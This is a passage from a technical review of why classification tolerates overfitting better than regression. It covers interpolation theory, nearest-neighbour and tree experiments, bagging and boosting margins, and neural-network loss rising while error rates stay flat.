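The predicted sign is wrong when $Z$ and $\hat Z$ have opposite signs, which means $\mathrm{SU}\cdot Z^2+\mathrm{CN}\cdot ZV<0$. Dividing by $Z^2$ turns this into $V/Z<-\mathrm{SU}/\mathrm{CN}$. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows the Cauchy distribution, which falls below $x$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan x$. Therefore

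$$\text{error rate}=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SU}}{\mathrm{CN}}\right).$$

A small squared error requires survival (SU) close to 1 and contamination (CN) close to 0. A small error rate only requires CN to be small compared with SU.

| Survival | Contamination | Mean squared error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
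| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Predicting zero for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1. The model in the second row has a squared error only slightly below that, but it gets the sign right for 97% of new applicants. The third row has almost the same squared error as the second, but its classification error rate is eight times as large.

Muthukumar and colleagues point out that the formula here resembles Friedman's, which also depends on a ratio. The one here is exact because the features themselves are normal.

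### Where the signal goes

A simplified version of the model shows why survival can be so low. Suppose $K$ irrelevant features exactly match the true feature for every past applicant, but are unrelated to it and to each other among new applicants. Muthukumar and colleagues obtain such copies from sine and cosine waves, since a fast wave sampled at a few evenly spaced points can look exactly like a slow one. The true feature and its copies are indistinguishable in the training data, so the method relies only on the size of the coefficients. It favours the true feature by dividing the penalty on its squared coefficient by $L$.

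Let $a$ be the coefficient of the true feature and $b$ the coefficient of each copy. Fitting the training data requires $a+Kb=1$, and the method minimises $a^2/L+Kb^2$. The solution has $a=Lb$, which gives

$$\mathrm{SU}=a=\frac{L}{L+K},\qquad \mathrm{CN}=\sqrt K\,b=\frac{\sqrt K}{L+K},\qquad \frac{\mathrm{SU}}{\mathrm{CN}}=\frac{L}{\sqrt K}.$$

With $L=900$ and $K=8{,}100$, survival is 0.1 and contamination is 0.01, as in the second row of the table. The copies together receive nine tenths of the credit, and on past applicants their contributions agree and add up to 0.9 of the signal. On new applicants their contributions are unrelated and mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of only 0.01. Regression requires $L$ to be much larger than $K$, while classification only requires $L$ to be much larger than $\sqrt K$.

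The full model with normal features has no exact copies of the true feature, but combinations of irrelevant features can imitate it on the training set. Muthukumar and colleagues let the number of features grow as $d=n^p$, with $p>1$. A group of $n^r$ favoured features, with $r<1$, includes the true one. Each favoured feature has variance $n^{p-q-r}$, so a larger $q$ favours the group less, and all the others have variance close to 1. They proved that the errors converge as follows. The last column gives the ranges for $p=3/2$ and $r=1/2$.

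| Condition on $q$ | Mean squared error | Error rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q<1-r$ | 0 | 0 | $q$ below 0.5 |
| $1-r<q<1-r+\frac{p-1}{2}$ | 1 | 0 | $q$ from 0.5 to 0.75 |
| $q>1-r+\frac{p-1}{2}$ | 1 | 1/2 | $q$ above 0.75 |

The simplified version gives the same thresholds if $K$ is the number of features per example, $n^{p-1}$, and $L$ is the favoured variance, $n^{p-q-r}$. The first threshold is at $L = K$, and the second is at $L = \sqrt K$.

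The errors can approach these limits slowly. At $q=0.625$, the middle of the range where only classification succeeds, the ratio $\mathrm{SU}/\mathrm{CN}$ grows roughly as $n^{1/8}$. Ignoring constant factors, reaching a 10% error rate takes about 8,000 examples, and reaching 3% takes about 100 million.

### Regression fails because the signal shrinks

Regression fails in the middle range even though its labels in this model contain no noise, since the bank sees $Z$ exactly. It fails because the interpolator spreads the signal over too many features, so its predictions for new applicants are all close to zero. The middle range therefore does not show that fitting noise ruins regression but spares classification.

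Noisy regression labels would not change this. To isolate the effect of the shrinking signal, Muthukumar and colleagues chose the feature variances so that fitting noise does no lasting harm. There are far more unimportant features than examples, and the interpolator uses them to fit the noise, which then has little effect on new predictions.

Ridge regression with penalty $K$ also shrinks a coefficient by the factor $L/(L+K)$. The many weak features act like a built-in ridge penalty. In the middle range this penalty is too strong for regression, so a model that fits its training data perfectly is over-smoothed on new data. Friedman showed that such smoothing need not harm classification.

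Most of the damage to regression is also easy to repair. Multiplying every prediction in the second row of the table by 10 gives the first row, and the squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.01. A bank could estimate the multiplier from a small set of applicants that it kept out of training. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) analyze a related noise-free model. They find a range of sample sizes in which any linear combination of the training examples that predicts new cases well must overshoot the training labels. The overshoot is so large that predicting zero would fit those labels better.

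The middle range is therefore good evidence that classification tolerates predictions on the wrong scale. It provides little evidence about whether classification tolerates memorised noise better than regression does, because memorised noise harms neither task in this model.

### Flipped labels

Classification labels carry less information than the values of $Z$ because they give only signs. Interpolating the signs instead of the values multiplies survival by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, in the limit. If a random share $v$ of the labels is flipped, an applicant whose true sign is $+1$ has an average label of $(1-v)-v=1-2v$, and survival is also multiplied by $1-2v$.

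Suppose flipping labels leaves contamination unchanged, and $\mathrm{SU}/\mathrm{CN}$ is 10 without flips. With 10% of labels flipped, the ratio falls to 8 and the chance of predicting the wrong sign rises from 3.2% to 4.0%. With 40% flipped, the ratio is 2 and the chance is 14.8%. For any fixed $v$ below 1/2, the ratio still grows without limit in the first two ranges of $q$, so the chance of a wrong sign goes to zero.

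A linear classifier with enough features can fit wrong training labels with little harm to its accuracy on new data. The one-nearest-neighbour rule keeps making errors from wrong labels however large the training set grows, because it copies the label of the nearest training point.

The result assumes that the features are normal and that the true signal lies entirely within the favoured group, and the proof doesn't extend to kernels, whose features depend on one another in complicated ways. The result also assumes a decision threshold of zero, the value towards which the predictions shrink. If the bank instead used the regression model in the second row of the table to find applicants with a surplus above 0.5, the model would select fewer than one in a million applicants, although about 31% qualify.

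### Clusters, intercepts and combined inputs

Classification has a smaller advantage over regression in a different model of the data. In *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution in Binary Classification*, Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025) studied two clusters of inputs, one per class, with opposite centres and the same spread. Their classifiers include the minimum-norm interpolator and versions with a ridge penalty. If the clusters are normally distributed, the chance of misclassifying a new applicant with a correct label is $\Phi(-m/s)$, where $m$ is the model's score at the centre of the applicant's cluster and $s$ is the standard deviation of scores within the cluster. As with survival and contamination, this chance depends only on the ratio of the two quantities.

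Moving the clusters apart at first makes classification easier. But when some labels are flipped and the clusters are very far apart, the guarantee stops improving. It then depends only on the spread of the features, and the conditions for benign overfitting become the same as in regression. This is probably because interpolation fixes every training score at $+1$ or $-1$ however far apart the clusters are, so the score at the centre can't keep growing, while the scatter from fitting flipped labels remains. For flipped labels, Tsigler and colleagues proved only a lower bound on the ratio, but they expect it to be close to the true value. Their bounds also reproduce the upper threshold of Muthukumar and colleagues, up to constant factors.

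Researchers found that, without flipped labels, a stronger ridge penalty brings no substantial gain when the many weak features already act as a penalty. The best ridge penalty can even be negative, which partly undoes the shrinkage those features cause.

Most of this theory leaves out the intercept, the constant that practical classifiers add to the score. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, showed that overfitting can still be benign with an intercept. Adding one is equivalent to giving every example the same extra feature, which makes the examples more alike and harder to interpolate. Kondo's proof therefore assumes more total variance in the features, and the most when some labels are flipped. If all the features have the same variance, the existing conditions already cover this extra requirement. The requirement is larger for 1% flipped labels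 than for 10%, and Kondo acknowledges that this odd pattern may come from the method of proof.

Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, turned the comparison of survival and contamination into a general test for the one-feature model. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the true feature. Order the other features by variance and set aside the $k$ strongest, where $k$ is the smallest number that leaves the rest with a total variance much larger than $n$ times the largest of them. Write $S$ for the total variance of the rest and $R$ for their effective number, which is $S^2$ divided by the sum of their squared variances. The test quantity is

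$$\Delta=\Big(1+\frac{S}{n\lambda}\Big)^2\Big(\frac kn+\frac nR\Big).$$

The first factor is one over the square of survival, and the second measures squared contamination. If $\Delta$ goes to zero as the data grow, interpolation is benign for classification. The converse also holds as long as $k$ stays below a fixed fraction of $n$. For the features that Muthukumar and colleagues used, this test gives the same upper threshold they found.

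Liu and Xia used this theory to study what happens when a learner combines two sets of features, such as a bank's own records and a credit agency's. In one construction, regression and classification both succeed with either set alone, but only classification succeeds when the sets are combined. In another, classification succeeds with either set alone but fails when they are combined, because the extra features add contamination faster than signal. They also mention that other researchers have extended the theory to more than two classes and to nonlinear classifiers.

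### Data with a fixed number of input variables

The results showing benign overfitting in linear models require many more features than examples. In most applications, the number of input variables stays fixed as the data grow, so a model that interpolates smoothly has fewer ways to fit noise without much effect on its predictions for new inputs.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) studies functions that pass through every noisy label and are nearly as smooth as any such function can be, where smoothness means that the function and its derivatives are small on average. It proves that, for a range of smoothness levels, the excess loss of every such function stays above a positive constant however large the training set becomes. The proof relies on mislabelled points that are well separated from other examples. A smooth function that passes through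 a wrong label must stay near it for some distance around the point, and these neighbourhoods together cover a share of the input space that does not shrink to zero as the training set grows.

The theorem assumes a continuous loss, so it doesn't cover the error rate. But the same reasoning suggests that classification would suffer too. If a model passes smoothly through a flipped label of $-1$ where the truth is $+1$, its score is negative throughout the neighbourhood around that point, so it misclassifies everything there.

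Karhadkar and colleagues also describe a 2023 result by Kornowski and colleagues on two-layer neural networks trained on data with a single true class and some flipped labels. With $n$ training examples, overfitting was benign when the number of input variables was at least of order $n^2\log n$, which is about 7 million for 1,000 examples. With a single input variable, overfitting was only tempered.

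Fitted noise could hurt regression much more than classification, even with few variables, because an interpolating model can shoot far above or below the data in the gaps between training points. Suppose its predictions miss by 0.1 for 99% of inputs and by 100 for the remaining 1%. The mean squared error is about 100, almost all of it from the rare large misses, while the average absolute error is only 1.1. The large misses can put at most 1% of decisions on the wrong side of the threshold. Karhadkar and colleagues cite an example from Joshi and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that two-layer networks with one input variable and the smallest weights that fit noisy data are tempered under absolute loss and catastrophic under squared loss.

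## Experiments with nearest neighbours, decision trees and voting

Nearest-neighbour rules and decision trees train quickly, so a researcher can fit them to many training sets and count how often the predicted class changes. Friedman and Domingos both ran such experiments between 1997 and 2000. Friedman's nearest-neighbour classifiers did best when they averaged thousands of neighbours, while on Domingos's data a single neighbour was often best.

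### Friedman's simulations

Friedman generated inputs with 20 variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The class depends only on the first variable, and is 1 if that variable is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The labels contain no noise, so the Bayes error is zero, and a neighbour's label differs from the input's only if the neighbour lies across the boundary. For each training-set size from 100 to 12,800, Friedman drew 20 training sets, varied the number of neighbours $k$, and measured squared estimation error and error rate on 20,000 new inputs.

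As the sample size grew from 100 to 12,800, the lowest squared error halved, from 0.165 to 0.083, while the lowest error rate fell by a factor of almost 13, from 0.165 to 0.013. The best $k$ for squared error rose only from 10 to 17, but the best $k$ for the error rate grew almost in proportion to the sample size, reaching $7{,}953$, more than half of the training set.

In 20 dimensions, even the nearest examples are far away, and many of them lie across the boundary. The following numbers are illustrative, not Friedman's. If 60% of an input's 17 nearest neighbours have the right class on average, the majority vote is wrong for about 20% of training sets, and the squared error is 0.174, of which 0.16 comes from bias and 0.014 from variance. If using 1,001 neighbours lowers the average share with the right class to 55%, the squared error rises to 0.203, but the majority vote is wrong for fewer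 than one training set in a thousand. Boundary bias stays negative because the share is still above half.

Irrelevant variables also raise the error rate less than the squared error. With 12,800 examples, going from 2 variables to 20 raised the best squared error 36-fold, from 0.0023 to 0.0829, but the best error rate only about sixfold, from 0.0022 to 0.0130.

Friedman then changed the problem in two ways that make boundary bias positive for many inputs:

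| Problem, 12,800 examples | Best squared error | Best error rate, threshold 1/2 | Best error rate, shifted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, boundary at 1/2 | 0.083 ($k=17$) | 0.013 ($k=7{,}953$) | no shift needed |
| Classes 3 to 1, boundary at 1/2 | 0.078 ($k=14$) | 0.105 ($k=9$) | 0.016 ($k=4{,}400$) |
| Equal classes, boundary at 3/4 | 0.094 ($k=20$) | 0.096 ($k=43$) | 0.018 ($k=8{,}714$) |

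In the second problem, class 1 examples are three times as common, and so three times as dense on their side of the boundary. For an input on the class 0 side, class 1 has the majority when more than a quarter of the neighbourhood's volume lies across the boundary. (Friedman gives the figure as a third, which is the ratio of the volume across the boundary to the rest.) Boundary bias is then positive, so the rule did best with a small neighbourhood, and its error rate was still 0.105. Counting every class 0 example three times, which has the same effect as raising the threshold from 1/2 to 3/4, makes boundary bias negative everywhere. Using thousands of neighbours then helps again, and the error rate falls to 0.016.

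In the third problem the classes are equal in size, but class 1 occupies only a quarter of the space, so near the boundary it is again three times as dense as class 0. The best threshold was 0.55, and a threshold of 3/4 gave more errors than 1/2. A small neighbourhood at the boundary contains the classes in a ratio of 3 to 1, so the threshold should be 3/4 there, but a neighbourhood that covers most of the space contains them in nearly equal numbers. This fits Friedman's finding that the best threshold was close to 3/4 with two variables, where neighbourhoods are small, and close to 1/2 with twenty.

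### Thirty benchmark data sets

Domingos used 30 real and artificial data sets from a public repository, on tasks such as diagnosing diabetes, judging credit applications and identifying types of glass. He set aside two thirds of the examples in each data set as training data and drew 100 bootstrap training sets from them. He made each bootstrap set by drawing examples at random with replacement until it was as large as the original training data. He then tested the 100 resulting classifiers on the remaining third. Because noise is very hard to estimate, he assumed there was none.

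For decision trees, Domingos limited the number of levels that C4.5 could grow. On most data sets, bias fell steeply over the first few levels and then flattened out. Variance increased with depth on 26 of the 30 data sets, usually much more slowly than bias had fallen. The error rate was lowest with a single level on 6 data sets, at an intermediate depth on 10 and with no limit on 14. The full-depth tree therefore overfitted on 16 data sets, in the ordinary sense that a smaller tree made fewer mistakes.

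For nearest neighbours, Domingos tried odd values of $k$ from 1 to 21. The error rate was lowest at $k=1$ on 13 data sets, at $k=21$ on 11, and at an intermediate value on only 6. Between $k=1$ and $k=21$, average bias rose by 4.9 percentage points and net variance fell by 0.8, so the error rate rose by about 4 points. Predictions became steadier on inputs where the main prediction was right, which accounted for 0.5 points of the fall in net variance, and less steady where it was wrong, which accounted for the other 0.3. On data sets with many classes, variance sometimes increased up to about $k=10$, because more neighbours produced more ties, which the program broke at random.

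Domingos concluded that these results contradict Friedman's hypothesis that very large values of $k$ should help. He proposed that boundary bias turns from negative to positive for most examples as $k$ grows, which cancels the benefit of low variance.

### Why the two studies disagree

Domingos's largest $k$ was 21, so on the 11 data sets where $k=21$ did best, a larger value might have done better still. In Friedman's first problem, the best $k$ for classification was more than 30% of the training set at every sample size, and it was 57 with only 100 training examples. The benchmark data sets glass and sonar each have just over 200 examples, about 140 of them for training, so 21 neighbours is only 15% of the training set.

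Domingos's explanation also matches Friedman's finding that, with unequal classes, heavy smoothing failed until the threshold was adjusted. The benchmark study varied $k$ but kept the ordinary majority vote, so it tested Friedman's advice on smoothing but not on adjusting the threshold. It also included problems with more than two classes, which Friedman's analysis does not cover.

The split between bias and variance is less reliable than the error rates. If every applicant repays with probability 0.9, the single-nearest-neighbour rule has an error rate of 18%, and the Bayes error is 10%. The rule's main prediction over independent training sets is repayment, so it has no bias, and variance adds the other 8 percentage points.

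Domingos's procedure would divide the same 18% differently. The nearest neighbour in the original file appears in about 63% of the bootstrap training sets, as Breiman calculated in *Bagging Predictors* (1996), so the main prediction is almost always that neighbour's own label, even if the neighbour defaulted by chance. With noise set to zero, the estimated bias is the share of test applicants whose outcome differs from their neighbour's, which is 18%, and the estimated net variance is zero. All the harm from copying noisy labels then counts as bias. For a related reason, Munson and Caruana drew half-size samples without replacement in *On Feature Selection, Bias-Variance, and Bagging* (2009), citing Bouckaert's finding that bootstrap sampling gives less reliable estimates of bias and variance.

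None of this changes the measured error rates. On mostly small data sets, with an ordinary vote and the usual range of $k$, more averaging raised the mean error rate. Friedman's simulations show that the best amount of smoothing for the error rate can be hundreds of times the best amount for squared error, depending on the sign of the boundary bias. They cannot show how often real problems behave this way, and Friedman warned that the first example was designed to be highly susceptible to irrelevant variables. Friedman also pointed to two studies on real data in which a small $k$ had made the method look worse than it was, one of them Henley and Hand's work on consumer credit risk.

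### Bagging for numbers and for classes

Bagging reduces variance and changes little else, so its effect on each loss indicates how much variance was costing. Breiman bagged decision trees on eleven classification data sets and five regression data sets, using 50 trees for classes and 25 for numbers. Some of the results were:

| Data set | Measure | Single tree | Bagged trees | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
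| Waveform (simulated, 3 classes) | error rate | 29.1% | 19.3% | 34% |
| Heart attack survival | error rate | 4.9% | 2.8% | 43% |
| Diabetes | error rate | 25.3% | 23.9% | 6% |
| Letter recognition | error rate | 12.6% | 6.4% | 49% |
| Boston house prices | mean squared error | 20.0 | 11.6 | 42% |
| Ozone levels | mean squared error | 23.9 | 18.8 | 21% |
| Friedman #1 (simulated) | mean squared error | 11.4 | 6.1 | 46% |

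Across the data sets, error rates fell by 6% to 77% and squared error by 21% to 46%. These percentages are hard to compare because both measures include noise that no method can remove. Breiman suspected, for example, that the gain on the diabetes data was small because the trees were already near the lowest possible error rate.

The noise is known for four simulated problems, one in classification and three in regression. The Bayes error on the waveform classification data is 14%, so bagging cut the excess error from 15.1 points to 5.3, a reduction of 65%. *Using Iterated Bagging to Debias Regressions* (Breiman, 2001) lists the noise variance of the regression problems, and subtracting it from the squared errors gives reductions of 51%, 60% and 55%. Bagging therefore removed about as large a share of the avoidable loss in classification as in regression. This is evidence against the idea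 that a tree's variance hardly affects classification error, although it comes from only one classification problem and from trees that Breiman had already pruned.

Breiman found that bagging the single-nearest-neighbour rule left its error rate unchanged to the first decimal place on all six classification data sets he tried. In regression, bagging the same rule reduced the squared error on seven of nine data sets, for example from 18.6 to 10.5 on the Boston house prices.

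Both results follow from the bootstrap probabilities. The nearest neighbour is in 63% of the resamples. When it is missing, the second nearest usually takes its place, and so on. A bagged prediction is therefore a weighted average of the neighbours' outcomes, with weights of about 0.63, 0.23, 0.09 and smaller. The squared weights sum to 0.46, so averaging should cut the variance due to noise by slightly more than half. This agrees with Breiman's measurements on the Friedman #1 problem, where the variance fell from 13.2 to 5.8.

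In classification, the nearest neighbour's weight of 0.63 always outvotes all the others combined, so bagging moves the estimated probability away from 0 or 1 but never across 1/2. For the applicants who repay with probability 0.9, bagging reduces the squared estimation error from 0.09 to about 0.04 and leaves the error rate at 18%. The threshold that keeps estimation errors from raising the error rate also keeps improvements from lowering it, so all of the classifier's excess error remains here.

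### Large trees or small trees

In his 2001 experiments, Breiman found that the best trees for classification were smaller than the best trees for regression. If classification tolerates variance better than regression, they should be larger, other things being equal. Ordinary bagging leaves bias almost unchanged, so Breiman added further rounds in which new bagged trees predict the errors of the earlier ones. He computed the error on each training example using only trees whose resample left that example out, because trees trained on an example fit it too closely. The rounds stop when the errors start to grow.

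On nine regression data sets, this method was always most accurate with unpruned trees, though small trees came close on some. Breiman then applied the method to eight two-class problems by coding the classes as 0 and 1 and predicting class 1 when the output exceeded 0.5. On these problems, trees with 2 to 10 leaves did best, and the error rate of unpruned trees was on average 13% higher than that of the best small trees.

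That comparison somewhat favours the small trees, because Breiman chose the best of nine sizes by looking at the test error. Comparing only two-leaf trees with unpruned trees avoids this selection. The two-leaf trees had a lower error rate on five of the eight data sets, including heart disease (15.6% against 18.8%), and a higher one on the other three, most clearly on sonar (23.0% against 14.9%).

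These results fit Friedman's view that a classifier can accept bias in exchange for low variance. They don't directly contradict Domingos's finding that full-depth trees were best on 14 data sets. Domingos measured single trees, and a small single tree has no later rounds to correct its bias.

Munson and Caruana measured both losses on the same models, single and bagged trees trained on 19 classification tasks with increasing numbers of input features. Adding features gives a tree more chances to fit noise in the training data. On some tasks, the extra features harmed neither kind of model. On others, single trees got worse after a certain point but bagged trees did not. In a medical prediction task with 63 features, for example, the single tree did best with between five and ten, while the bagged trees improved up to about 50 and then stayed level.

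Munson and Caruana found qualitatively the same patterns under squared loss and zero-one loss. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether overfitting affects the two losses differently, with no sign that overfitting these trees raised squared loss without also raising the error rate. However, the trees smoothed their probability estimates by combining each leaf's estimate with those of the branches above it. Unsmoothed trees, which give estimates of exactly 0 or 1, might have shown a larger difference.

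### Boosting after the training error reaches zero

Domingos also boosted C4.5 trees with AdaBoost for up to 100 rounds. The error rate fell on 21 of the 30 data sets, rose on 3 and stayed the same on the rest. On average, lower net variance accounted for 2.5 percentage points of the improvement and lower bias for 0.6. Boosting made predictions vary less both where the main prediction was right, which lowered the error rate by 3.0 points, and where it was wrong, which raised it by 0.5.

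Boosting sometimes works by reducing bias rather than variance. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) boosted trees with a single split, which have high bias. On one simulated problem, the error rate fell from 40.6% to 12.2%. By Breiman's definitions, bias fell from 32.3 points to 2.7, while variance rose slightly, from 6.7 to 8.0. Boosting seems to reduce whichever is larger in the base learner, bias or variance.

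Schapire and colleagues also constructed a case where variance causes nearly all the error and bagging still does poorly. Each input has seven measurements, each of which gives the right class 90% of the time, and the learner picks the one that worked best on its training set. A vote among all seven is wrong only 0.3% of the time. With 500 training examples, boosting had an error rate of 0.6%, but bagging had 5.6%, because the measurements that happened to do well in the original sample also did well in most of its resamples.

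Their best-known experiment used the letter-recognition data. One C4.5 tree misclassified 13.8% of test letters, and 1,000 bagged trees misclassified 6.6%. With boosting, the combined classifier made no training mistakes after five trees, when its test error was 8.4%. Test error fell to 3.1% after 1,000 trees, although the classifier by then contained more than two million tree nodes. In *Arcing classifiers*, Breiman likewise noted that boosting beat bagging on a number of real data sets if it ran far past zero training error.

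A training error rate of zero means only that every vote on the training set has the right winner. The size of the majority can still change. After five trees, 7.7% of the training letters had a voting margin below 0.5, and after 100 trees none did. Schapire and colleagues proved that, with high probability over training sets, every weighted vote satisfies the following bound for every $\theta>0$:

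$$\text{error rate}\;\le\;\Pr_{\text{train}}(\text{voting margin}\le\theta)+\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{D}{n\,\theta^2}}\right).$$

The first term is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$. In the second, $n$ is the number of training examples, $D$ is the VC dimension of the individual classifiers, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of voters, so adding trees that widen the margins can lower it even though the classifier gets larger. Schapire and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too loose to predict error rates.

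Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested the margin explanation by designing arc-gv, a boosting algorithm that makes the smallest training margin as large as possible. Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost but made more mistakes on new cases, so Breiman judged the explanation incomplete.

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, reproduced the result on five data sets with trees of 16 leaves. AdaBoost had a lower test error than arc-gv on all five, for example 3.5% against 7.7% on a set of radar signals, despite its smaller margins. But arc-gv built deeper trees, which averaged 9.7 levels on the breast cancer data against AdaBoost's 7.9. Allowing deeper trees greatly increases the number of possible trees with 16 leaves, which makes $D$ larger in the bound.

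When Reyzin and Schapire repeated the comparison with one-split trees, which all have the same depth, arc-gv usually had the larger minimum margin. AdaBoost had much larger margins on average (0.27 against 0.07 on the breast cancer data) and a slightly lower test error on four of the five data sets. These results are consistent with the bound, but they support Breiman's point that larger margins alone do not guarantee fewer mistakes.

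Voting does not always protect against overfitting, either. Schapire and colleagues describe a base learner whose classifiers each single out one point of the input space and give the same answer everywhere else. Boosting it can bring the training error to zero by memorising the training examples one at a time, without improving predictions for new cases. Wrong labels cause a similar problem for AdaBoost, which gives mislabelled examples more weight each time it misclassifies them.

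Random forests, which bag trees and randomise the features available to them, can be accurate even when their individual trees are very poor. Breiman's *Random Forests* describes a simulation with 1,000 input variables and 1,000 training examples in which a single tree did only slightly better than random guessing, while the forest's error came close to the Bayes error.

A forest of fully grown trees can fit its training labels exactly. Suppose everyone in a group of applicants repays, but the file wrongly records one of them as a default. About 63% of the resamples include that record, and each tree grown on one of them predicts default for that exact applicant, so the forest's vote reproduces the wrong label.

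A new applicant nearby gets the wrong prediction only from trees that were trained on the bad record and place the applicant in the same leaf as that record. If 70% of the trees trained on the bad record place the applicant in its leaf, 44% of all the trees predict default and the vote is correct. The wrong label changes the decision only where that share is above 79%. With bagged single-nearest-neighbour rules, the share is always 100% when the bad record is the closest one, so bagging could not help them.

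In this example, memorised noise hurts classification less than regression. The forest makes the right decision for the nearby applicant, but its averaged estimate of the probability of repayment is 0.56, while the true value is 1.

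## Neural networks whose test loss rises while test error does not

When a neural-network classifier trains for many epochs (passes over the training data), its cross-entropy on new cases often falls and then rises, as squared error does in an overfitted regression model. The error rate on the same cases stays flat or keeps falling.

### Early curves on images

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network, then the standard kind for images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used no regularization and tracked the network's performance on validation images it had not trained on.

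| Epoch | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error | Length of the weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% | 16.5 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% | 19.6 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% | 20.3 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% | 27.5 |

The validation loss more than doubled while the error rate fell by over a quarter, so choosing the network with the lowest loss in this table would have meant choosing the one with the most mistakes. But nearly all the improvement in error came before epoch 400, while the network was still fitting its last few training images. After that, the loss rose by half and the error rate fell by 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images in 10,000. The late epochs are good evidence that loss can rise without an increase in mistakes, but weak evidence that long training reduces mistakes.

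In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 110-layer network on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. When they cut the size of the training steps at epoch 250, loss and error both dropped sharply. The test loss then rose again, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

Poggio, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Theory IIIb*, varied network size instead of training time. They trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 without regularization and increased the number of parameters well beyond the number of training images. The test error did not increase, but the test cross-entropy rose somewhat. They thought the shape of the loss function exaggerated this rise.

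### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer measurements show the pattern in fine-tuning, where an existing model is trained further on a smaller data set for a particular task. *Switchcraft* (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to choose which larger AI model should handle a request, using 20 random seeds. The average validation loss was lowest, at 0.303, after four or five epochs. Micro-F1, an accuracy measure that depends only on the predicted labels, rose slowly to about 0.91 in epochs 7 to 12. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) fine-tuned a Turkish language model to detect stigma about stuttering. On both of its tasks the validation loss was lowest at epoch 4, while the average F1 score over the classes was highest at epoch 15 on one and epoch 11 on the other. F1 was nearly level after the first few epochs in both studies, so they mainly show that the decisions did not get worse.

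Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems with worked solutions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token (a word or piece of a word). On the test problems of GSM8K, which are school-level word problems, perplexity was about 4.5 times as high after ten epochs as after three, an increase of about 1.5 in cross-entropy per token, while accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.4%. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, ten epochs raised perplexity from 1.66 to 4.08 and accuracy from 37.8% to 50.6%.

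Ruan and colleagues also report that accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, stayed at about 25% while perplexity rose from 4.5 to 40.5. This is weak evidence that accuracy withstands overfitting, because GPQA questions have four options and guessing would also score 25%.

Loss and accuracy are less closely linked in these tasks than in ordinary classification. Perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to one reference solution, but accuracy counts any solution that reaches the right answer. A model that strongly favours a different valid solution therefore has a high loss and a correct answer. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for 50 epochs on simulated household tasks. Validation loss was lowest within the first few epochs, but the success rate could keep improving much later, even on tasks harder than those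 in training. Some late versions of the model suddenly did much worse.

Multiple-choice questions give a cleaner comparison, because the model's answer is the option with the lowest cross-entropy. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. After the validation loss began to rise, the cross-entropy rose on both the right and the wrong options, but faster on the wrong ones, so the gap between them kept widening.

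Accuracy eventually suffers too, but Ni and colleagues found that it usually starts to fall long after the loss starts to rise. When they trained standard language models on one billion tokens repeated 96 times, models with eight billion parameters did worse on benchmarks than models with one billion.

### Why the outputs keep growing

With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is the score times the label. It is positive for every finite $v$, so a classifier that gets every training example right can still lower its training loss by scaling up all its scores.

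Gradient descent increases the score $v$ slowly. With a single training example and suitably scaled units, $v$ grows at the rate $1/(1+e^{v})$, which is close to $e^{-v}$ once $v$ is large. After training time $t$, $v\approx\ln t$, so the training loss falls as $1/t$ while the score grows without limit.

Soudry and colleagues proved the general result for linear classifiers whose training classes are separable. The weights after $t$ steps are

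$$w(t)=\hat w\,\ln t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the support vector machine's solution and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set. The length of the weight vector goes to infinity, and its direction settles on the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The nearest examples decide the direction because each example pulls on the weights in proportion to about $e^{-v}$, which is largest for the smallest $v$.

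The direction settles much more slowly than the loss falls. Doubling the number of steps halves the training loss, but halving the distance to the final direction requires roughly squaring the number of steps. A classifier can therefore keep changing its decisions long after its training loss is close to zero.

The maximum-margin separator usually misclassifies some new cases. For those cases, $v$ is negative and $|v|$ grows, and the loss is close to $|v|$. Soudry and colleagues proved that if this separator misclassifies even one validation case, the validation loss grows at least in proportion to $\ln t$.

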